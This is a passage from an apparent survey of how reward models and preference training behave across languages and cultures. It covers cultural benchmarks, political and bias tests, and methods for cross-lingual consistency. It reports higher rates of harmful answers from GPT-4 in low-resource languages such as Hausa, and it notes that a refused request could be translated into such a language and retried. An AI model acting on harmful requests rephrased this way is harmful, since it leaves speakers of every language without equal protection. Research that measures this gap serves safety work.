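The similarity may arise partly because the main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama 3.3's default answer, which was one of the four answers to each prompt. That answer usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. The analysis therefore discards many more American choices than Indian ones, and probably many of the most secular choices, which could hide some of the difference between countries.

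Only the Indian sample allows a comparison of languages within one country. Its participants were split evenly between Hindi and English, giving roughly 500 judgements per prompt in each language. Samples of this size are usually large enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points on a single prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues combine the two languages in their results for India. A comparison would also have the same weakness as Lee's comparison of Spanish and English interviews, because participants chose their language. The survey therefore does not show whether preferences differ by language when country and prompt are the same.

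Countries differ more clearly when researchers ask people about their values directly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers from a large international values survey to predict which of five countries, including India, Brazil and Japan, a respondent came from. It was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Everyday requests for travel tips or writing help probably reveal these differences less than questions about family duties or religion do.

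Agarwal and colleagues had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people into about 500,000 preference pairs, all in English. Training a chatbot on one country's pairs moved its answers closer to that country's cultural profile, so a model can learn such preferences even when the language stays the same. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more typical of their country's values. But they weren't asked which answers they preferred, and a stereotyped answer could seem typical.

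### An invitation and a drug dose

Suppose someone asks how to turn down a dinner invitation from an elderly uncle. Answer A recommends sending a short, friendly message. Answer B recommends phoning him, giving a reason and suggesting another day. In families where a plain refusal is normal, 80 percent of people might prefer A, but in more formal families, where it would hurt the uncle, only 30 percent might. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A would score 1.39 higher than B in the first setting and 0.85 lower in the second. If a developer pools equal numbers of judgements from both settings, 55 percent favour A, and the reward model learns to score A 0.20 higher in both.

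Training a separate reward model for each language would solve only part of the problem. Suppose 70 percent of the people who ask in Hindi come from formal families and 70 percent of those who ask in English do not. A would then win 45 percent of the Hindi judgements and 65 percent of the English ones, so best-of-n selection would return B in Hindi and A in English. This suits 70 percent of the people in each language but not the rest. A better reward model would rank the answers in either language using any information about the family in the prompt.

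With a drug dose, the setting should not change which answer wins. The usual limit for paracetamol in a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours. Suppose answer C gives this limit in stiff Hindi, while answer D says 6 grams in fluent and respectful Hindi. If 90 percent of annotators choose C in English but only 60 percent in Hindi, the reward model will learn a gap of 2.20 in English and 0.41 in Hindi. The smaller gap would not be a Hindi preference for higher doses. The annotators have probably reacted to the style or failed to check the number, so the developer should correct the labels. (HelpSteer3's annotators could look up facts online, which helps to prevent such errors.)

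### A benchmark of ten cultures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether reward models recognise culturally appropriate answers. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each paired with one language. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language, such as the meaning of idioms. For each question, a reward model picks the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

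Language models wrote all the answers. For the best one, the researchers gave a strong model the question together with reference material about the right culture. For the other three, they deliberately gave models material about the wrong culture. Three people checked 200 sets of answers per culture, with over 80 percent agreement. These are some of the results:

| Reward model | Type | German (%) | Arabic (%) | English (%) | Average of ten (%) |
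|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative judge | 83.4 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative judge | 85.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2 27B | Classifier | 78.1 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Classifier | 75.3 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 71.0 |

Eight of the ten best models scored lowest on the Arabic questions. The two classifiers in the table, whose preference data had only English prompts, beat the generative judges on English questions but had lower averages. This would be expected if English preference data teach a model more about English-speaking cultures, although the questions also differ between cultures. Some 7-billion-parameter models trained to reason before judging scored only about 40 percent on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions.

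Models did best on safety and worst on values, the category where it is least clear that there should be a single best answer. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, and people within a country disagree about many of them. One set of Arabic questions also cannot represent every Arabic-speaking society. Because the wrong answers draw on material about other cultures, a model might pass by matching facts to a culture, without being able to predict which of two locally plausible answers people prefer.

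CARB scores were still a better guide than accuracy on translated English pairs to how useful a reward model is for cultural questions. The researchers used 17 reward models to train chatbots, then tested the chatbots on other cultural benchmarks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, which uses translated English pairs, explained less than 10 percent.

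Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models rely on surface cues. For 300 answers about Arab, Chinese and Spanish culture, they either changed the central cultural fact or made a change that should matter less, such as removing the name of the culture, rewording the answer or translating it. The best of five classifiers and the best two of five generative judges reacted most to the changed fact. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes. The evidence is less direct for the judges, because the researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to an answer instead of asking for a verdict.

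In another test, they kept the question in one language and translated the answer into the others. Some classifiers favoured English answers even when the question was in another language. By contrast, English often scored lowest in Zhou and colleagues' audit, where the question and answer were always in the same language. An offset measured in one setup may therefore not apply in the other.

To reduce the reliance on surface cues, the researchers trained generative judges to write culture-specific criteria before choosing an answer. During training, a judge earned a reward for choosing correctly, and a larger one if its criteria had made the correct choice more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 62.6 to 78.8 percent. But an existing reasoning judge reached 75.5 percent after retraining on the same data, so most of the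 16.2-point gain probably came from the data and only about three points from the new method.

### Small reward models trained on cultural norms

A specialised reward model can be much smaller than a general one. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and had a language model write social situations in which a norm matters but is never stated. They covered 19 cultures. Other models suggested what to do in each situation, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could see the norm, graded the suggestions from 1 to 5. The researchers trained two classifiers on the resulting preferences, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and used them to select the best of 16 answers on two benchmarks:

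| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 4 | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 54.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 4 | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM | 27 | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70 | 3.83 | 55.4 |

The NormCompass results favour CRISP, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded both CRISP's training data and the test answers. CultureForest is a more independent test. All seven general reward models that Yuan and colleagues tried on it did worse than random choice, and they did worse when selecting from 16 answers than from eight. On these questions, then, the models rewarded something that makes answers slightly less appropriate.

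In one of the paper's examples, a departing employee in a German office receives a gift, and the norm is to open it straight away. One answer recommends opening it in front of the group, and another recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. CRISP scored the first answer higher, while the general reward models scored the second higher, although it goes against the norm. In further tests with answers of similar length and fluency, general reward models often scored a fitting answer above a vague one. They were less reliable when the alternative was polite but wrong.

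Reinforcement learning with the larger CRISP model raised the CultureForest score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot from 56.2 to 57.6. Training with a Skywork model of the same size lowered it to 24.0. A drop this large may have causes other than bad cultural advice. Yuan and colleagues attribute a much smaller drop in another run mainly to answers in an invalid format.

Nobody from the cultures concerned supplied the preferences that CRISP learned. Two people checked GPT-5.6 Sol's grading of 100 answers and agreed with it about as much as they agreed with each other, but they too could see the norm. Their agreement shows that the grader applied the written norms as people would, but not whether Germans in that office would want the gift opened or how many would mind if it weren't.

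Yuan and colleagues also gave CRISP the name of the culture with each situation, and the examples and prompts they publish are in English. This separates culture from language, which most of the other datasets don't do. But chatbot users rarely state their culture, and a reward model that has to infer it from the language alone would treat Hindi speakers in Delhi and London alike.

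## How trained models behave in different languages

Users see a chatbot's answers but never its reward model's scores. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but helps with the same request in Hausa, its reward model may have scored refusals lower in Hausa. The answers are only indirect evidence of this, because reward is one of several things that shape them.

### What shapes an answer besides reward

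In theory, RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). Suppose a reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer in both English and Hausa, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(4), or about 55. A chatbot that refused half the time in English before training would refuse 98 percent of the time afterwards. If it refused only 5 percent of the time in Hausa before training, it would refuse 74 percent of the time afterwards. It would then give harmful answers 2 percent of the time in English and 26 percent of the time in Hausa, even though the reward scores were the same in both languages.

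The starting probabilities come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and from instruction tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Comprehension matters too, because a model cannot deliberately refuse a request that it does not recognise as dangerous. Developers may also run separate filters on requests and answers, which can work better in some languages than in others. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter trained on harmful prompts in nine languages, with a focus on Southeast Asia. It improved the success rate by 48 percent over LlamaGuard, a filter centred on English.

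Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on pretraining in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o to answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a particular country, in that country's language, and compared its answers with the actual survey averages for 21 pairs of country and language. The share of websites in a language accounted for 44 percent of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4o and 72 percent for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

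The study counted an answer as wrong if it missed the real average by at least half of that average. An average of 2 therefore allowed an error of less than 1 point, while an average of 8 allowed almost 4, so reversing a scale could change the error rate. Countries whose languages have few websites also differ from other countries in many ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models learn less about a society when they are trained on less text in its language.

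### GPT-4's answers to harmful requests

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-4 gave harmful answers in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They machine-translated a set of harmful English requests, then translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then graded each answer as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant.

The harmful rate that they report leaves out irrelevant answers. It averages 1 percent in the high-resource languages and 30 percent in the low-resource ones, although their introduction gives 35 percent for the second group. Combining the harmful rate with the share of relevant answers gives the breakdown of all answers:

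| Language | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) | Irrelevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Russian | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Turkish | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Armenian | 61 | 21 | 18 |
| Urdu | 53 | 19 | 28 |
| Hausa | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Kamba | 47 | 18 | 35 |
| Igbo | 45 | 27 | 28 |

Across the nine low-resource languages, GPT-4 refused about 52 percent of the requests, answered 22 percent harmfully and gave irrelevant answers to 26 percent. More than half of the answers that were not refusals were irrelevant, which suggests a problem with comprehension at least as much as with values.

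The translations could also have caused some of the difference. Shen and colleagues used NLLB 1.3B, a smaller version of the translation system that lowered scores when Gureja and colleagues tried it on M-RewardBench. A poor translation can hide what a request is asking for, and a poor back-translation can turn a clear refusal into nonsense. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety tests that let models write freely, because weak grammar can look like unsafe behaviour. Its alternative is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, so these rates do not describe current chatbots.

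### Safety training with translated preferences

To find out whether safety training could close the gap, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They translated a set of English preferences about helpful and harmless answers into several high- and low-resource languages. In supervised training, the model imitated the preferred answers. The researchers also trained one reward model on the preferences in all the languages and used it for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2:

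| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Relevant answers, high-resource (%) | Relevant answers, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised training | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Supervised training lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 11.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. (The paper reports reductions 3 points larger for the high-resource languages, apparently because it subtracts the final rates from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4.) Shen and colleagues conclude that safety training hardly helps a model in languages that are rare in its pretraining data.

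The gap in the harmful rate between high-resource and low-resource languages came from supervised training, which uses no reward model. According to the paper's description of its method, reinforcement learning started from the model that had already had supervised training. The gap was 13.2 points before reinforcement learning and 12.0 after it. Reinforcement learning with the reward model raised the harmful rate again, by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 in the low-resource ones, so the reward model did about equally badly in both groups.

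The preference model may have done badly because it ranked answers poorly, or because the training algorithm made poor use of good rankings. The rates of harmful answers can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the preference model's pairwise accuracy in each language, on preferences not seen in training, would help.

Meta's version improved much more in the high-resource languages, but Meta did not say which languages its safety training covered. Even after that training, nearly two thirds of the answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant. Leaving out irrelevant answers also affects the results for the high-resource languages. As a share of all requests, harmful answers in those languages rose from roughly 26 to 32 percent, because the chat version gave relevant answers far more often.

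Shen and colleagues also tried supervised training in one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages. Training in a low-resource language didn't help in either group, possibly because of the quality of the translated training data. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that training in English to reduce toxicity carried over to other languages.

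### What later work found

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of safety in low-resource languages, selected from about 1,500 records. They conclude that protection is still weaker in these languages. The causes they list include uneven pretraining, a lack of preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of what models learn about safety in English.

Some studies suggest that safety training can work better than it did for Llama 2. Paul and colleagues trained a Hindi model on translated preferences and found that 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Noisy translation may therefore explain part of the earlier failure, at least in languages that translation systems handle reasonably well.

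Liang and colleagues identified a small set of weights linked to safety in a model's high-resource languages. Without collecting new preferences, they edited the model so that it processed harmful requests in low-resource languages more like those in high-resource ones. This reduced harmful answers with little effect on general reasoning. The result suggests that the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests but often failed to do so in less familiar languages. A reward model built on such a language model might have the same weakness, but that would need a separate test.

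Translated requests also miss dangers specific to a place. Lemofouet and colleagues cite examples in which a model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would probably not include those products. Newer benchmarks therefore add requests written by native speakers or base their questions on regional laws. Fewer of these benchmarks exist for African languages than for the languages of other regions.

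### Political answers in three languages

Harmful requests have a fairly clear right response, whereas political questions usually don't. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. It has 62 statements and places respondents on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model rated its agreement with every statement four times in each language, without seeing its other answers.

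All five models scored on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, and 14 of the 15 scores on the other axis were libertarian. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which scored 4.8 points further right and 4.2 points more authoritarian than in English, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Newer models shifted less, and often in the opposite direction. Four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the axis, ranked in a different order in Spanish or French than in English, though some of these models had nearly equal scores.

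Random variation does not explain the larger shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues calculated each shift separately in the four runs, and the most robust shifts were more than twice their standard deviation across runs.

To check whether the official translations had caused the shifts, the researchers made new Spanish and French versions with the machine translator DeepL. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. The models' average answers to the two versions of each statement correlated at between 0.93 and 0.97, except for GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83. Of the 13 shifts that had held up when the researchers resampled the statements, 12 held up again with the new translations.

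However, a model's position can shift even when its answers stay highly correlated. The researchers also reworded all three questionnaires by translating them into German and back. In English, answers to the original and reworded statements had an overall correlation of 0.92, yet four of the five models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Small changes in the same direction on many statements can add up to a noticeable shift without lowering the correlation much.

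The table compares two of the language differences across all three versions. Each cell gives the results for the official questionnaire, the new translation and the reworded version, in that order.

| Model | Spanish minus English, economic axis | French minus English, social axis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 / +2.7 / 0.0 | +4.2 / +3.5 / +3.8 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 / −0.6 / −1.9 | −2.4 / −2.0 / −2.4 |
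| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 / +0.3 / −1.0 | −0.8 / −1.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.0 / +0.6 / −1.5 | −0.6 / −1.0 / −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 / −1.2 / −1.6 | −2.0 / −2.3 / −1.7 |

For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the French differences on the social axis barely depend on the wording. The Spanish differences on the economic axis depend on it heavily, and for most models they are no larger than the effect of rewording the English statements. Because the rewording was done by translating into German and back, it may have changed what some statements mean, so part of its effect may not be due to wording.

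A second political test also produced differences between languages, but not the same ones. Only Mistral Large moved to the economic left in Spanish on both tests. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore interpret their results as a measurement problem and do not argue that a model holds different political beliefs in each language. They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from websites that help voters choose a party and found almost no overall differences between five Western European languages.

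### How much answers vary within one language

A difference between languages means little until researchers know how much answers vary when the language stays the same. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this variation for 12 models and ten questions from international values surveys, all in English. They repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation. Then they tried 30 versions of the prompt, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated:

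noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repetitions + spread over wordings) / spread between models

The ratio of the spreads, each measured as a standard deviation, was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), so a single answer often could not distinguish a model from the group average. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about as far apart as some countries are on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 other versions of a question about homosexuality differently from the first.

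The 42 percent is a conservative figure because adding the two spreads overstates their combined effect if they are independent. With spreads of 1 and 1.5 and a signal of 2, adding the spreads gives a ratio of 1.25, while the usual formula for independent errors gives √(1² + 1.5²) / 2, or 0.90. The "signal" is just the difference between models, which may have nothing to do with culture.

A model's answers vary with the wording of the question, so a difference between its Hindi and English answers that is smaller than this variation is not evidence that language has an effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging answers over many wordings. If the effects of 30 wordings are independent, the average varies only about 18 percent as much as a single answer.

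Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same 225 scenarios in English and Russian. Each scenario offered two defensible choices, one closer to obedience or religious values and the other closer to personal freedom or secular values. The share of each kind of answer differed between the languages by about 3 percentage points on average, while random halves of the repeated answers in one language differed by at most 0.13 points. The models ranked in roughly the same order in both languages, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.79 on the two value axes.

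Of the 22 comparisons, 11 show a statistically significant shift after correction if each of the roughly 3,200 answers per model, axis and language counts as a separate observation, but none does if each scenario counts once. The second method is better for predicting what would happen with other scenarios, because the models gave nearly the same answer every time, so repetition added little information. In Russian, 10 of the 11 models moved towards the freedom side, but they all read the same translation, which could have pushed them in the same direction.

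### Lower bias scores outside English

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, applied the same idea to social bias. The study compared ten open models in English and seven other languages on 362 short texts, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. One text, for example, says that a nurse completed a night shift, and continues with either "She was exhausted" or "He was exhausted". The stereotype score is:

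score = exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(c)]

Here s is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped continuation, and c is that of the other continuation. A score of 0.5 means both are equally likely under the model.

The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language for every model. The drop ranged from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. When Kumar reworded the English texts, mostly by translating them into another language and back, the average changed by about 0.008. The drop in Spanish is therefore no larger than this noise, but the drops in Hindi, Swahili and Korean are clearly larger.

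The average can be closer to 0.5 in Hindi even if the models are no less biased, because preferences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose two texts score 0.70 and 0.60 in English and 0.80 and 0.30 in Hindi. The average falls from 0.65 to 0.55, although the model's preferences are stronger in Hindi, where both scores are further from 0.5.

In the data, too, scores in most other languages were as far from 0.5 as in English, but they often favoured different continuations. A text's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Translation errors explain little of this, because the correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that a language model judged fully faithful.

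Kumar also checked whether scores in other languages were unreliable. Scores for Hindi texts and their Hindi rewordings had a correlation of 0.84. This was an easier test, because the rewordings kept the words that distinguish the two continuations and left 41 percent of the text passages unchanged. Still, the result makes it unlikely that random scores caused the low correlation with English. The models may have learned different stereotypes from Hindi text, or an American stereotype may express something else in Hindi, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

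### Do human questionnaires measure values in models?

The studies of political and cultural values use questions written for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score on such a test need not mean the same thing for a model. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and weight their questions according to how answers go together in a particular human population. Researchers would have to show that the same pattern holds in models, which is again a problem of measurement invariance, this time between people and models.

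Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested part of this objection with 56 models and a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some items measure a trait directly, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism. Others are reversed, such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, they assume that:

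average on direct items = trait + bias

average on reversed items = (6 − trait) + bias

The bias is a response style, in this case a general pull towards high or low numbers. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on direct items will score low on reversed ones, so their averages on the two sets of items will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation) / 2.

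Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. Among the models, the correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them would still leave the share at about 78 to 87 percent.

Bias explains 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models on a personality questionnaire in one language, not of the difference between a model's English and French answers. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, but not political or cultural values. The share would also be high if all the models had nearly the same trait value, since the trait could then explain little of the variation. Most of the models were small. The ten proprietary ones had about half as much bias on average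 as the others, though still more than the average person.

Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to what models write. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten values for each of eight open models using the models' answers to standard values questionnaires. They then ranked the values again by calculating how likely each model was to write each of five possible answers to real requests for advice or opinions, where each answer was linked to particular values. Two versions of the questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaire rankings and the request rankings was only about 0.3.

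The five answers to each request were fixed in advance, so the method does not measure what a model would write freely. But people's questionnaire responses did help predict which of these answers they found similar to their own thinking, so badly chosen answers are unlikely to be the only reason for the weak connection in models.

### Which findings survive the objection

The rates of harmful answers depend on translation and grading, but not on questionnaires. Kumar's result also holds, because it compares the probabilities that models assign to particular sentences and does not require the models to have a human trait.

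In the political tests, some models reliably gave different answers to the same statements in French and English, and anyone who asks those questions in French will get the French answers. But these differences don't establish that a model is more authoritarian in French, or that its exact position on a map of values describes how it would advise a user.

Response bias may explain part of the difference between languages. If a model agrees with statements more readily in French, its position could shift even if its response to their content stays the same. GPT-3.5's move towards the centre on both axes in French could have a similar cause, if its answers in French depended less on the statements' content. Researchers could test this by adding a reversed version of each statement in every language.

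Researchers have to compare a model before and after preference training in each language to isolate the effect of reward on its behaviour. A difference between languages that is measured only after training, however accurately, may have existed beforehand. For a model trained with DPO, the same comparison also gives the implicit reward.

Weeber and colleagues came close to this comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Weeber's team trained models with DPO on political preferences in English only, and that the models' answers then shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. This is better evidence that learned preferences carry over between languages than any comparison of finished chatbots. But all five are well-resourced Western European languages, and the same training might have a much smaller effect in Hausa or Igbo.

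## What consistency would require and attempts to produce it

Weeber's team trained models on English-language political preferences, and the models' answers shifted almost equally in five languages. Whether a developer should want this depends on the behaviour. A chatbot that gives the right dose of paracetamol in English should give the same dose in Hindi, but advice based on English tipping habits would mislead someone in Japan.

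### Which behaviours should match

A consistent reward model would have to pass a different test for each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and firm limits | Drug doses, honesty, refusing to help with serious harm | Same order after translation, and the same score wherever a filter uses one cut-off |
| Shared aims with local expression | Respect, directness | Same score for answers that achieve the aim equally well in their own language |
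| Local matters | Law, custom | Agreement with local judges |

A literal translation is a poor test of respect, because the translator has to choose among Hindi words for "you" that differ in politeness. Researchers would do better to collect answers written in each language and have bilingual judges match those that are equally respectful. The judges need to be bilingual because separate groups of Hindi and English speakers may use a rating scale differently.

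For local matters, the language of a question is only a clue to the right answer. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where they expect "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese. But an English-speaking visitor asking about a restaurant in Tokyo needs the answer "no".

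Local judges may also disagree. Suppose 60 percent of Hindi speakers prefer the religious answer to the grieving user. A reward model that predicts 58 percent has learned their preferences well, but one that predicts 95 percent greatly overstates the majority, even though it ranks the answers in the same order.

Advice on grief doesn't fit into one row of the table, because kindness is a shared aim but the value of religious comfort depends more on the person than on the country. Developers should therefore classify their test items before they see any scores. Otherwise they could excuse any awkward disagreement between languages as cultural.

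### The case for uniform values and the case for local ones

The best argument for uniform values is that people should have the same protection whatever language they write in. GPT-4 refused harmful requests less often in Hausa than in Russian, so anyone refused in Russian could translate the request into Hausa and try again. Developers state their basic commitments in general terms. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets the goal that the chatbot Claude should be "safe and beneficial across all circumstances". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduces its red-line principles by calling human safety and human rights "paramount". Neither statement mentions language, but an exception for Hausa would contradict both.

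The best argument for local values is that the people who write a uniform standard have a culture too. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, applies this argument to constitutions, the written principles that some developers use in training. The study chose 55 World Values Survey items on which countries differ strongly, and put them to Claude both as survey questions and as requests for advice. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* also supports adaptation, arguing that AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". It reports that governments want more than translated systems.

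OpenAI can hold both positions as long as they apply to different behaviours. They conflict when a local law requires something the developer regards as a breach of human rights, such as a model refusing to discuss a banned religion. The developer then has to decide which commitment comes first, and it can't settle that by testing a reward model.

A model's behaviour can also differ between languages without anyone having clearly asked for it. Anthropic analysed the values that Claude expressed in 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* summarises the main contrast in its title and describes the method's explanatory power as limited. The warmth could be a fitting way to express care in Hindi or an accident of training, and some of it could come from what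 people ask for in Hindi. Asking Hindi speakers which tone they prefer would help distinguish these explanations.

### A protocol for finding faults

Survey research suggests four additions to the usual translated benchmark. None of the studies discussed so far combined them all.

**Items written in several languages.** Native speakers originally write half of the items in Hindi and half in English, as in the proposed experiment with bilingual annotators. The test therefore includes subjects that an English author might never think of.

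In bilingual double labelling, the same annotators judge each pair in both languages, several weeks apart and in random order. If their choices stay the same but the reward model's choice changes, the inconsistency probably comes from the model. If their choices change but the model's doesn't, the model is applying one language's preferences to the other. People who speak only one of the languages should label the items too.

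As in that experiment, researchers subtract the share of choices that change when the same comparison is repeated in the same language. A classifier reward model always gives the same text the same score, so a paraphrase can replace the repeat.

Suppose a model's choice changes on 9 percent of 1,000 pairs after translation and on 6 percent of another 1,000 after paraphrasing. The difference is 3 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 4.9. If the researchers decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 5 points, the model passes. With only 200 pairs in each set, the interval would be about −1.3 to 7.3, and the result would be inconclusive.

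Cross-language anchor pairs, which compare an English answer with a Hindi one, can fix the reward model's language offset during training and measure it afterwards. Some pairs are faithful translations, which should tie, and others contain a deliberate error on one side. If the model scores the Hindi side of the faithful pairs 1.5 points higher on average, its offset is 1.5 points in favour of Hindi. The pairs should include both good and bad answers, so that researchers don't mistake faults the model misses in one language for an offset.

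### How RankC measures agreement

Most attempts to make models more consistent report RankC, a measure from *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). It compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. For each depth j, it takes the share of the top j answers that the two rankings have in common, then averages these shares with weights that fall steeply:

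RankC = Σ w_j × (answers shared by the two top-j lists / j), where w_j is proportional to e^(−j)

With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a model has to say where Charles II of Spain was born, and in English it ranks Madrid first, Naples second and Vienna third:

| Ranking in Hindi | Shared in top 1 | Shared in top 2 | Shared in top 3 | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Naples, Vienna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
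| Madrid, Vienna, Naples | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Naples, Madrid, Vienna | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Vienna, Naples, Madrid | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |

RankC doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a model that put Naples first in both languages could also score 1. It also doesn't correct for chance. Two random rankings score 0.38 on average with four answers and 0.16 with ten, so scores from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable.

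### Direct Consistency Optimization

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency by comparing two ways of getting a model's answer to a question in, for example, Hindi. The model either answers in Hindi directly, or answers an English translation of the question and has its answer translated back. It is consistent if both ways produce nearly the same distribution of answers, after allowing for differences in how confident it is in each language.

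Their training method, Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO), needs parallel questions and candidate answers but no labels that mark the right ones. It moves the model towards this target:

new P(Hindi answer) ∝ old P(Hindi answer) × [old P(English translation)]^β

The formula for English is the same, but with the languages swapped and a separate β. If the two values of β multiply to 1, both languages end up with the same ranking. In RLHF terms, the reward for a Hindi answer is β times the log probability that the starting model gave to its English translation, so the model's answers in one language serve as the reward model for the other.

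Suppose the only candidates are Madrid and Naples:

| Setting | Probability of Madrid in English | Probability of Madrid in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% |
| β = 1 in both languages | 86% | 86% |
| β = 0.1 in English, 10 in Hindi | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The last setting leaves the model's English preferences almost unchanged and shifts its Hindi preferences to match them. If the model had wrongly favoured Naples in English by the same margin, it would have ended up favouring Naples just as strongly in Hindi.

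Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they aligned English with one other language at a time, Qwen2.5 14B's average RankC on a general knowledge test rose from 68.6 to 81.2 percent, and its accuracy outside English rose from 58.1 to 66.6 percent. Accuracy can improve without labels because the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers, so a confident right answer in one language outweighs a less confident wrong answer in the other.

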